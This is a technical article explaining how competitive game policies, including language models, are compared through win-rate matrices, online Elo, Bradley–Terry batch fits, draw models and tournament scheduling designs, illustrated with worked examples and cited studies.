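# Evaluating competitive policies with Elo ratings and paired win rates

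## What head-to-head results measure

A competitive policy is a fixed rule or trained model that chooses moves in a game against an opponent, such as a chess engine, a poker bot, a simulated boxer, or a language model that argues one side of a debate. People who build these policies want to know which of two is stronger and whether a new version improves on the previous one. They mostly find out by having the policies play each other many times. They then report the results as a table of win rates or as one number per policy, usually an Elo rating, named after the physicist who devised it for chess players around 1960.

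Much of machine learning doesn't need head-to-head results. *Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Raparthy and Patel, 2021) distinguishes evaluating an agent on a task from evaluating it against another agent. An image classifier that correctly labels 90 of 100 test photographs scores 90% against a fixed answer key, regardless of how other classifiers perform. A chess engine that wins 90 of 100 games may be very strong or may have had a weak opponent, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

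### Why average reward is a poor guide

Most competitive policies learn by reinforcement learning, which shifts them towards moves that led to more reward. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the usual reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If there are no draws, a policy that wins with probability p has an average reward of 2p − 1 per game, and p depends on both the policy and the opponent. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for its agent-training toolkit, gives this dependence on the opponent as the reason to follow a rating during training instead of the accumulated reward.

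Self-play makes this problem worse because the learner trains against copies of itself, so the opponent improves too. Against an exact copy, p is one half and the average reward is zero throughout training. Against a copy from 10,000 games earlier, the reward reflects only what the learner has gained since. If the learner beats that older copy 55% of the time at every point in training, its average reward stays at 0.10 even though the policy keeps improving.

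Reward can even fall while skill rises. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in by ramp, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, and the seekers learned to ride on top of a box up to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Their reward kept falling after this advance because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues warn that reward cannot show whether two sides are improving in step or have stagnated.

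An obvious remedy is to test the learner now and then against opponents that never change. *PyTAG* (2024), a framework for training agents on tabletop games, does this every 20,000 training steps, with five games against each of three fixed players: one that moves at random, one that looks a single move ahead, and one that runs a tree search over simulated continuations. In most of the games the learner's win rate against its own earlier versions hovered near 50%. In tic-tac-toe it dropped almost to zero, which was good news, since competent players draw, and the finished agent did draw about 90% of its games against the tree search. In the card game Exploding Kittens the fixed opponents brought bad news. The learner won around 30% of its games against the tree search with no visible improvement over the whole of training, so there the flat self-play curve really did mean that nothing was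 happening. (Five games per test is a tiny sample, and only large changes can show up in it.)

Average reward is also an unsafe way to compare training runs, because it depends on how evenly matched the training games are. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for a two-player version of Exploding Kittens with five recipes, which differed in the older agents the learner first imitated and the opponents it then played. Among the five runs with the same update rule, the learners' win rates near the end of training ranged from 66.0% to 81.6%. The run with the 66.0% win rate produced the champion of the final tournament.

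### Scores, win rates and the matrix

For measurement, a game is one complete play from a starting condition to a result. Evaluators decide what counts as complete. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), which simulates badminton, counts a single rally as a game. Each policy scores 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Chess tournaments already used this scoring in the 1920s, according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001), a translation of a paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The tournaments were round robins, in which every player met every other equally often, usually twice with alternate colours.

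The win rate of one policy against another is its total score divided by the number of games:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / games

If a draw counts as half a win, 40 wins, 30 draws and 30 losses give a win rate of 55%, the same as 55 wins and 45 losses. The win rate therefore doesn't show how often the two policies drew, and a published percentage may not follow this convention. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) tests the final policy over 1,000 games against each of its checkpoints, the versions saved during training, and emphasises that wins and draws together exceed 50% against every one. This is a weaker claim than a win rate above 50%, because 10 wins, 50 draws and 40 losses give 60% wins and draws but a win rate of 35%. The distinction hardly matters in the paper's boxing game, where the final policy won more than 80% of its games against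 every earlier checkpoint.

A pool is the set of policies that an evaluator rates together. Take a pool of three, A, B and C, and let each pair play 100 games without draws. A beats B 55–45, A beats C 55–45, and B beats C 95–5. These are the games won by the policy in each row:

| | against A | against B | against C | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 of 200 |
| B | 45 | – | 95 | 140 of 200 |
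| C | 45 | 5 | – | 50 of 200 |

Dividing each count by 100 gives the win-rate matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is policy i's win rate against policy j. The last column gives each policy's average win rate against its two opponents.

| | A | B | C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The numbers are one instance of a family of three-player games in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023). The example treats the percentages as exact, although two equal players split 100 games 55–45 fairly often by luck.

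Opposite entries sum to 1 because the two players' scores in each game total one point. The entries are 0.55 and 0.45 for A and B, the same for A and C, and 0.95 and 0.05 for B and C. In the notation of Bertrand and colleagues, P<sub>ij</sub> = 1 − P<sub>ji</sub>. The diagonal entries, where a policy plays itself, are 0.50 if it plays both sides of the game equally often. Three of the nine entries therefore determine the rest. A pool of n policies has n(n − 1)/2 such entries, or 1,225 for the 50 agents in one of Ananda Kumar's tournaments.

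The averages in the last column therefore always have a mean of one half. Here they are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.25, which sum to 1.5. If all three policies became much better at chess in the same proportion, the matrix could stay the same. Win rates inside a pool measure only differences within the pool, so to learn anything about absolute strength, the evaluator has to add an opponent from outside it.

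When the pool consists of checkpoints from one training run, the matrix also shows progress over time. If the checkpoints are sorted from oldest to newest and each one beats all its predecessors, every entry below the diagonal exceeds 50% and every entry above it is less than 50%, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) points out. Actual runs come close to this pattern but don't match it exactly. Under one training method in that comparison, checkpoints after the 37th lost to the 20th through the 26th, which a plot of win rates against recent checkpoints would have missed. Ding tested badminton checkpoints against 30 opponents from the same run and found that later versions usually beat earlier ones, with patches of exceptions. Each entry came from 200 rallies and is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so some of the fainter patches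 may be noise.

### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks which policy is best may want to know whether A beats B, which policy wins the most games against this pool, or which would win against opponents outside the pool. A single entry of the win-rate matrix answers the first question, and a row average answers the second. The matrix has no entries for opponents outside the pool.

In the example, the best policy depends on the goal. A wins both of its pairings, so it is the right choice for anyone who needs a policy that beats each of the others. B wins 140 games to A's 110, so it is the better choice for scoring the most points in a round robin among these three, even though it loses to A. B leads only because it beats C by a wide margin, while A barely beats C. Without C, A would come out ahead. A reader who sees only the averages, or a single rating computed from them, will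 conclude that B is stronger and wrongly expect it to beat A.

This also happens in real tournaments with far more games. Ananda Kumar ranked agents both by games won and by matches won. A match consists of all the games between two agents, and the agent that wins more than half of them wins the match. In the 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair, one agent won the largest share of its games, 58.5%, but lost 11 of its 49 matches and came eighth by matches won. The top 20 then played again with 2,000 games per pair. The same agent won 53.9% of its games, the second-highest share, but won only eight matches and lost 11. It won an average of 64.6% of the games in the matches it won and 46.1% in those it lost, so it beat weaker agents by a wide margin and lost narrowly to most of the others, much as B does. The agent that won the largest share of its games, 54.5%, won all 19 of its matches.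 With that many games, the disagreement between the two rankings is unlikely to be due to chance.

Games within a pool can't establish how its policies will do against outside opponents, however many are played. If a fourth policy, D, were added to the example, it might beat A nine times in ten and lose to B, or the reverse. The 300 games already played are compatible with both. One of the Exploding Kittens recipes differed from the baseline only in a setting that made the learner meet fixed opponents more often and saved copies of itself less often. Its three agents in the top-20 tournament finished 16th, 17th and 20th by matches won. But when Ananda Kumar tested the 20 agents against a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, all four did worst against this recipe. The language models won 7.3% of games against its agents and 14.8% against the baseline's.

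That evidence needs some discounting. The learner had played the random player and the rule-based bot in training, so only the language models were new to it. All three agents are also checkpoints of one training run, and the tournament champion did about as well against the language models (92.2% of games, compared with 92.5% to 92.8%). The results support a more modest claim, that tournament rank did not help predict which agents would do best against the language models. Across the 20 agents, the correlation between rank by matches won and rank against the language models was −0.12, close to zero.

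One of those language models, Qwen3-30B, won 10.5% of its Exploding Kittens games against the trained agents, 50.0% against the random player and 74.0% against the rule-based bot. All three win rates are correct, because each measures how well the model plays against a particular opponent.

A policy's hardest test against outsiders is an opponent built to beat it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists that opponent's win rate, called exploitability, as a measure alongside Elo ratings and games against a video game's built-in players.

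### Where ratings come from

Counting wins is a fair way to rank players if everyone has played everyone else equally often. Zermelo considered the case where they have not, such as a chess tournament that ends early. He modeled a player's chance of winning as that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and estimated the strengths as the positive values that made the actual results most probable. He tested the method on the 1924 New York masters' tournament. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* dates the paper to 1928, while *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives 1929. Few people noticed the paper, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts. The model is now named after them. Glickman could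 find no citation of Zermelo in this literature before 1955.

The United States Chess Federation asked Arpad Elo to overhaul its ratings in 1959. He said in *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* (Babcock, 1982) that he saw this as a measurement problem and started from basic probability theory. He called the rating values arbitrary, but kept four-digit numbers to avoid confusing players with a new scale, and put a strong club player at 2000. The World Chess Federation adopted the system in the early 1970s. Elo's formula converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of 10 to 1. AI researchers adopted both the formula and the scale. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) quotes ratings of 3,055 for the neural network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero alone and 5,185 for the program with search. *AlphaStar Unplugged*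 (2023) applies the chess model to agents for the strategy game StarCraft II and sets the game's built-in "very hard" opponent at 1000. Elo has since been used for language models too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) ranks the entrants in a cooperation contest mainly by Elo. Because Elo has known limitations, the organisers also used three other ranking methods, and the same three agents came out on top each time.

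## From game results to ratings

Ratings compress a win-rate matrix into one number per policy, and a formula predicts the win rate between any two policies from their ratings. Two common ways to find the ratings are online Elo, which adjusts the ratings of the two policies that played after every game, and a batch fit, which computes all the ratings at once from all the results.

### The Elo formula

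If policies A and B have ratings R<sub>a</sub> and R<sub>b</sub>, A's expected score per game against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub>)/400))

The expected score is a prediction of the win rate. Solving the formula for the ratings gives the lead that corresponds to a win rate w:

R<sub>a</sub> − R<sub>b</sub> = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(w / (1 − w))

The fraction w/(1 − w) is the odds of winning. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten.

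| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 35 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The same gain in win rate corresponds to a larger rating difference as the win rate approaches 100%. Moving from 50% to 55% takes 35 points, while moving from 91% to 99% takes 400. Large leads are therefore hard to measure. Winning 95 of 100 games corresponds to a lead of 512 points, and winning 97 corresponds to 604.

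### Updating after every game

In online Elo all policies start with the same rating, and after each game both players' ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K scales the rating change after each game. Suppose a policy rated 1500 plays one rated 1600, with K = 32. The lower-rated policy's expected score is 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and its opponent loses the same amount, leaving them at about 1520 and 1580. If it loses, it drops about 12 points, and if it draws, it gains about 4.5. When the 1600-rated policy wins 64% of the games, these gains and losses cancel on average. Otherwise, the gap tends to move towards the value that matches the results.

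The ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose policies A and B start level and split ten games 5–5, again with K = 32. A finishes 50 points behind B if it wins the first five and loses the last five, and 50 points ahead if the order is reversed. With K = 8, the gap between A and B is only 4 points in either case, but a small K makes the ratings slow to react to new results. A policy that won all ten games would lead by only 72 points with K = 8, compared with 221 with K = 32.

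Playing more games doesn't remove this noise if K is fixed. Between two equally strong policies that play only each other, the effect of one game on the rating gap halves about every seven games at K = 32. The gap keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points. At K = 1 the standard deviation is about 13 points, but the effect of a game takes about 240 games to halve.

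This forgetting is useful for human players because they improve and decline, so last month's games are better evidence of their current strength than games from five years ago. An update also needs only the two current ratings, which helps a federation whose members play all over the world. Chess federations can adjust K to the player, typically using 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

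A frozen checkpoint's strength doesn't change, and the evaluator usually has the complete record of its games, so ratings can be fit to all the games at once. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, gave both reasons when it abandoned online Elo in December 2023. Its online ratings had varied so much that the team shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders, computed Elo for each, and averaged the results. The averages were stable, but the confidence intervals from those shuffles were too wide because they included the noise of the online method. A batch fit gave nearly the same ratings and rankings, with better intervals.

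The switch also made Arena check whether its models were static, because a batch fit makes sense only if each name refers to a policy that stays the same. Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point lead that gives the March version an expected score of 57% against the June version. The gap might have come from a change in Arena's users between the two periods, so Arena brought the older version back to collect votes on both at once.

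In the same year, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, simulated the problem with 1,000 games between two models. They shuffled the order of the same results up to 10,000 times, starting both models at 1400 each time. When the stronger model had a 60% chance of winning each game, its rating rose clearly above the other's even in a single ordering. When the chance was near 50%, the ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering often gave the wrong final ranking, especially with a large K (they tried values from 1 to 64). Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings more stable.

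Shuffling can remove only the noise that comes from the order of the games, though. A model with a 51% chance of winning each game still has about one chance in four of losing the majority of 1,000 games, and if it does, any correct summary of the results will rank it second.

### Fitting all the games at once

The batch fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Write each policy's strength as γ = 10^(R/400). The Elo formula then becomes the rule that Zermelo used in the 1920s:

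P(i beats j) = γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>)

The best ratings are those that make the observed results most probable. Assume that the games are independent, let W<sub>i</sub> be the total points of policy i, and let N<sub>ij</sub> be the number of games between i and j. The logarithm of the probability of all the results, called the log-likelihood, is

ln L = Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>i</sub> ln γ<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>i<j</sub> N<sub>ij</sub> ln(γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>)

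At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero:

W<sub>i</sub> / γ<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> N<sub>ij</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>) = 0

Multiplying by γ<sub>i</sub> gives

W<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> N<sub>ij</sub> × γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>)

The left side is the policy's actual total and the right side is its expected total, so the fitted ratings are those that make the two equal for every policy. The ratings depend only on the schedule and each policy's total, not on the order of the games or which opponents a policy scored its points against.

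The three-policy example from the previous section shows the drawback. Each pair played 100 games, and A, B and C scored totals of 110, 140 and 50 points. The fit puts B 77 Elo points above A and A 155 Elo points above C.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Win rate from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 61% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
| B against C | 95% | 79% |

The predicted rates add up to the right totals (for B, 61 + 79 = 140), but each is about 16 percentage points off, and the first gives the wrong winner. This is an extreme case, chosen because no assignment of one rating per policy can reproduce it.

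In a balanced round robin, where every pair plays n games, ranking policies by rating always gives the same order as ranking them by total points. Suppose each policy also plays n imaginary games against itself, which add n/2 points to its total. Its new total must equal n times the sum of its expected scores against the whole pool, itself included. That sum is the same increasing function of rating for every policy, so a higher total always means a higher rating. In Ananda Kumar's 50-agent tournament, for example, a Bradley–Terry fit would have to rank first the agent that won the largest share of its games, even though that agent came eighth by matches won. In a balanced tournament, ratings therefore add only the distances between policies to the ranking by points. They are mainly useful when the schedule is uneven.

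### Solving the equations

The total-points equations have no closed-form solution for a pool of several policies, because each strength depends on all the others. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, described an iterative solution:

1. Give every policy a strength of 1.
2. For each policy, take the number of games against each opponent, divide it by the sum of the two current strengths, and add up the results.
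3. Divide the policy's total points by this sum to get its new strength.
4. Rescale the strengths so that they add up to a fixed number, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

In the example, step 2 gives A the sum 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, so its new strength is 110/100 = 1.1. B's new strength is 1.4 and C's is 0.5. On the Elo scale, with C at zero, A is at 137 and B is at 179 after this first pass. Their ratings are 157 and 217 after the second pass and 156 and 229 after the fourth, and they converge to 155 and 231.

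MM stands for minorization–maximization. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because the term −ln(γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>) combines two strengths. At each pass, the method replaces this term with its tangent line at the current strengths, which lies below the curve everywhere else. The resulting function is easy to maximize because each strength appears in separate terms. It equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and is never above it elsewhere, so maximizing it never makes the fit worse.

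Hunter credits the procedure to Zermelo and shows that it belongs to this wider class of methods. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* points out that the two algorithms are identical. The newer derivation therefore doesn't make the procedure faster, but it extends easily to other models, including ones with draws or a home advantage.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, used the same algorithm for a leaderboard of 39 language models that played ten games, from chess to bargaining. They refit the ratings to the whole record from time to time, because the models' parameters are fixed. Some games had three times as many episodes as others, so they weighted each result by one divided by the number of results in its game. The equations then use weighted totals, and every game counts equally.

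### Draws

The simplest way to handle a draw is to count it as half a win for each side. Plomecka and colleagues do this, as does Arena. Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) do the same in *ArtifactArena*, where robots designed by language models fight in simulation and a fight that lasts 300 seconds is a draw.

Roger Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that treats draws as a third outcome. Its probabilities stand in the ratio

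win : loss : draw = γ<sub>i</sub> : γ<sub>j</sub> : ν√(γ<sub>i</sub>γ<sub>j</sub>)

The extra parameter ν measures how common draws are and is fitted together with the strengths. At ν = 0 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Counting draws as half-wins and fitting Davidson's model can give very different ratings. In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards (2025) compared two records that both score 48–24, one with 48 wins, 24 losses and no draws, and the other with 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. Counting draws as half-wins gives a strength ratio of 2 for both records, a lead of 120 Elo points. Davidson's model gives a ratio of 2 for the first record but 4 for the second, a lead of 241 points, because its estimate for two players who have played only each other depends only on the ratio of wins to losses.

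Suppose one policy beats another 15–4 and they draw 81 other games. If draws count as half-wins, its score is 55.5 out of 100, which gives a lead of 38 points. Davidson's model puts the lead at 230 points whether there were 81 draws or none. Edwards considers this undesirable, since many draws between two players suggest that they are close in strength. Edwards recommends estimating the strengths from the scores first and fitting the draw parameter afterwards, so that it can't affect the strengths.

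Part of the disagreement is only about scale. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that ordinary Elo with half-wins is Davidson's model with the draw parameter ν fixed at 2, up to a scale factor. At ν = 2 the three terms add up to (√γ<sub>i</sub> + √γ<sub>j</sub>)², and the expected score simplifies to √γ<sub>i</sub> / (√γ<sub>i</sub> + √γ<sub>j</sub>), which is the Elo formula with the square roots as strengths. In Edwards's second record ν is exactly 2, so the strength ratio of 4 in Davidson's model is the same as the ratio of 2 in Elo.

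Fixing ν at 2 means assuming that equal players draw half their games, which is far from true in many games. The half-win method still predicts average scores sensibly, but it can't predict how often a game will end in a draw. In a balanced round robin, it gives the same ranking as Davidson's model because both rank players by total score. The half-win fit is the natural choice when the policies' win rates already count draws as half-wins.

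### Perfect records

If a policy wins all its games, the total-points equation has no finite solution, because the formula gives an expected score of 1 only for an infinite rating lead. The same happens when a group of policies wins every game against the others. Hunter takes the exact condition for a finite solution from a 1957 paper by Ford. However the pool is split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If this holds, there is a single best fit, and the MM passes reach it from any starting point. If two groups never play each other, ratings in one can't be compared with ratings in the other.

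One fix is a prior, a penalty that pulls every rating towards the middle. Plomecka and colleagues use one in the program that decides which games to play next. Their prior treats each strength, on a natural-log scale, as a draw from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If a pool has only two policies and one has won 20–0, its lead under this prior is about 460 points.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, add one virtual draw instead. They had AI agents write programs for 12 competitive games and rated each program against a frozen pool of human-written ones. The opponents' ratings stay fixed, so they only need to find the new program's rating, which is the one that makes its expected total score equal its actual total. The virtual draw is against an opponent with the pool's average rating. It adds half a point to the actual total and the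 expected score for that game to the expected total. If a program wins all 20 games against opponents with the average rating, its expected score per game must be 20.5/21, which puts it 645 points above them.

Both calculations use the same evidence, yet the leads differ by 185 points. The lead also depends on the number of games. With a virtual draw, 5–0 gives 417 points and 100–0 gives 921. A rating based on a perfect record indicates that the policy is much stronger than its opponents, but its exact value depends largely on the repair and the number of games.

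A weak prior stays closer to the data but can leave extreme rating gaps. On their leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues add about a hundred-millionth of a game per pair to avoid division by zero, so a 20–0 result between two policies would still give a gap of around 3,700 points. A weak prior also slows the calculation. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) proved in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* that the MM passes can converge arbitrarily slowly as the prior weakens.

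### The need for an anchor

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every policy changes no prediction. Game results therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale, and the evaluator has to set it by fixing the rating of one policy, called the anchor. Any policy can be the anchor, but the choice affects how stable the published ratings look.

Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model to zero when they publish a single leaderboard. In chess this was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rating was uncertain by about 100 points. If a weaker model joined, every rating would rise. For a leaderboard updated as new models arrive, they instead hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models at 165.49. This keeps the zero from moving, although individual ratings can still shift when the pool changes.

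Ratings from pools with no common anchor are not comparable. In Yang and colleagues' competition, a program rated 534 ranked first in the maze game Rollman, while one rated 2224 ranked fifteenth in the lane-combat game LOTA.

### When the model is wrong

Real games don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and votes from Arena. They fitted ratings on half of the games and checked whether information from that half improved the predictions of a second fit on the other half. If the model were correct, that information shouldn't help. It helped on all eight datasets, and on each one, chance would produce an improvement that large less than one time in 500 if the model were correct.

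One caveat is that the first version of the test found no violation for Arena and Hearthstone, and the team then designed a second version that did. The other is that with as many as 12.9 million games in a dataset, the test can detect even a small departure from the model, so rejecting the model doesn't show that its predictions are poor.

Online Elo predicted games fairly well in a comparison by Tang and colleagues. They had each method predict every game from the earlier ones and measured the average log loss, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.693. In five of the eight datasets, including StarCraft (0.571 against 0.583), Elo did better than a method that gives each player several numbers. Elo did worse in Go (0.644 against 0.637) and Hearthstone (0.690 against 0.685), and the two methods were almost equal in chess.

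Their explanation is that Elo performs online gradient descent. The difference between actual and expected score is the slope of the log loss, so each update is a small step that reduces the loss on the latest game. Even when the model is wrong and the players change, suitably shrinking steps guarantee that the average loss approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen with hindsight. The gap shrinks like √(N/T) for N players and T games. A richer model may eventually fit better, but it has more parameters to learn first. In these experiments, the simpler model usually did better when the total number of games was less than about 1,000 times the number of players.

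Most of the human datasets are well below that level, but tournaments among policies can far exceed it. Ananda Kumar's 50-agent round robin had 12,250 games per agent. With that much data, the finding doesn't justify choosing a single rating over the win-rate matrix.

Good predictions also don't guarantee a correct ranking when the schedule is uneven. Tang and colleagues constructed a pool of five players in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. Only four pairings are played: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. Even with unlimited data, the fitted ratings put player 3 about 640 points above player 2.

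Player 3 has played only player 5, the weakest of the five, and wins 99% of those games, which puts it 800 points ahead of player 5. Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but the two never meet. Its lead over player 5 is instead estimated from games with player 4, which it beats 70% of the time and which beats player 5 only 51% of the time, for a total of about 155 points. A round robin would have ranked player 2 higher. In a simulation of 10,000 games on the original schedule, the two players' confidence intervals were far apart and in the wrong order, and more games on that schedule would have narrowed the intervals without correcting the order.

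## Choosing which policies play each other

The schedule that led to player 3 being wrongly ranked above player 2 used only four of the ten possible pairings among five players. Playing all ten would have given the right order but taken two and a half times as many games. Designing any tournament means balancing the number of games against what the results can establish, which gets harder as the pool grows.

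### Five designs and their costs

In a full round robin, n policies need n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of pairings. The other common designs leave out some pairings or play some more than others.

| Design | Who plays whom | Pairings | With 64 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 2,016 |
| Random pairing | pairs drawn by lot | at least about (n/2) ln n | 133 or more |
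| Swiss pairing | policies with similar records | (n/2) log<sub>2</sub> n | 192 |
| Gauntlet | every policy against k fixed opponents | n × k | 320 with five opponents |
| Adaptive scheduling | mostly pairs whose order is uncertain | depends on the results | up to 2,016 |

A pairing can consist of one game or hundreds. Only the round robin measures every entry of the win-rate matrix equally well.

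Random pairing approaches a round robin as the number of games grows. Tang and colleagues proved that, with this pairing and unlimited data, the fitted ratings rank the policies by average win rate even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With few games, most entries of the win-rate matrix stay empty.

Swiss pairing comes from chess tournaments with too many entrants for a round robin. After each round, the organiser pairs players whose scores are equal or close. Without draws, a field of 64 has 32 undefeated players after one round, 16 after two and one after six. The tournament produces a likely winner quickly, and in the later rounds most players face opponents of about their own strength.

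In a gauntlet, each policy under test plays the same k fixed opponents and never plays the other policies under test, so the evaluator compares policies only by their results against those opponents. PyTAG used three scripted players as the opponents. Each new policy adds k pairings, however many policies have already been tested. An adaptive scheduler uses the results so far to decide which pairs need more games.

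### Which results give finite ratings

Ford's condition for finite, unique ratings applies to all five designs: however the pool is split in two, each group must have won at least one game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses this condition as paths in a graph, which makes it easy to check. Each game adds an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a draw adds an arrow in each direction because it counts as half a win for both sides. The arrows must lead from each policy to every other, directly or through other policies.

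An evaluator can schedule games between any two groups of policies, but the weaker group may never win one, in which case the fitted Elo gap between the groups is infinite.

If there are no draws, six rounds of Swiss pairing with one game per round leave one of the 64 policies with six wins and another with six losses, so neither has a finite rating. Playing more rounds or several games per round usually fixes this.

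Connecting n policies takes at least n − 1 pairings. Random pairing needs more because it leaves some policies out by chance. It usually connects a large pool only when each pair has a better than (ln n)/n chance of being chosen. For 100 policies that is 4.6%, or about 228 of the 4,950 pairs. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that if every pair's chance exceeds this threshold by a factor of somewhat more than ln n, all the estimated gaps in strength approach the true ones as the pool grows. This holds even if some pairs meet far more often than others. The proof assumes that the strengths stay within a fixed range and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

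### Why close games are worth more

A connected schedule can still leave some rating gaps very uncertain, because a game gives less information when the two policies are less evenly matched. Suppose a policy wins with probability p. On a natural-log scale, where one unit is 174 Elo points, its expected score rises with its rating lead at a rate of p(1 − p). The result of one game also has variance p(1 − p). The information in a game is the square of that rate divided by the variance, which is p(1 − p).

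The information one game gives about the Elo lead is the product of the two sides' win probabilities, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. The standard error of the estimated lead, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is 174 points divided by the square root of the total information from all games.

| Win rate | Lead in Elo points | Information per game | Games for a standard error of 25 points |
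|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | about 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.19 | about 260 |
| 90% | 382 | 0.09 | about 540 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.01 | about 4,900 |

Near 99%, a change in the lead barely moves the win rate, so a lopsided match-up needs thousands of games to show it.

Suppose four policies are split into two groups. A beats B 220–180, C beats D 220–180, and the only games between the groups are ten between B and C, which B wins 6–4. The fitted ratings put A 35 points above B, B 70 points above C, and C 35 points above D. The 95% interval for the rating difference is about ±34 points within each group but about ±220 points between B and C, so B could be anywhere from 150 points behind C to 290 points ahead.

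Han and colleagues describe such a schedule as an electrical network. Each pairing is a wire whose conductance is the number of games times p(1 − p). The resistance between two policies is the variance of their estimated gap, and resistances in a chain add up. From A to D, the resistances are 1/99, 1/2.4 and 1/99, which total 0.44. Doubling the games within both groups would reduce the total only to 0.43, while ten more games between B and C would nearly halve it.

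The leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues shows the effect of close games. The 15 language models with the most episodes (complete plays of a game) ranked between 7th and 33rd of 39 and had 95% intervals 11 to 15 points wide. The 11 with the fewest episodes had intervals 14 to 17 points wide. They included the top three and the bottom two, whose games tended to be more lopsided.

### Fixed opponents need different strengths

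A gauntlet against one very strong opponent gives mostly lopsided games. Neumann and Gros (2022) encountered this problem in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, where they trained Connect Four agents to learn how playing strength grows with neural network size. In ratings from a pool of 1,326 agents, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 Elo points until the agents approached perfect play.

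Because all the agents in the pool had learned by the same method, the pattern might have depended on the choice of opponents. Connect Four is a solved game, so Neumann and Gros could also rate every agent against a solver that plays perfectly. This worked for agents close to perfect play. The weakest agent was almost 1,200 points below the solver, which corresponds to winning about one game in 1,000. Several agents never won a game, so they got a rating of minus infinity.

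Neumann and Gros therefore turned the solver into a series of opponents of different strengths. The solver gives each legal move a score q, which is higher for a faster forced win and lower for a faster forced loss. The weakened versions choose a move with probability proportional to e^(q/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0 the solver plays perfectly, and at a very high T it moves at random. Temperatures in between produced players of intermediate strength, so every agent had some opponents near its own level. The solvers also played each other, so a chain of games connected the weakest agents to the strongest.

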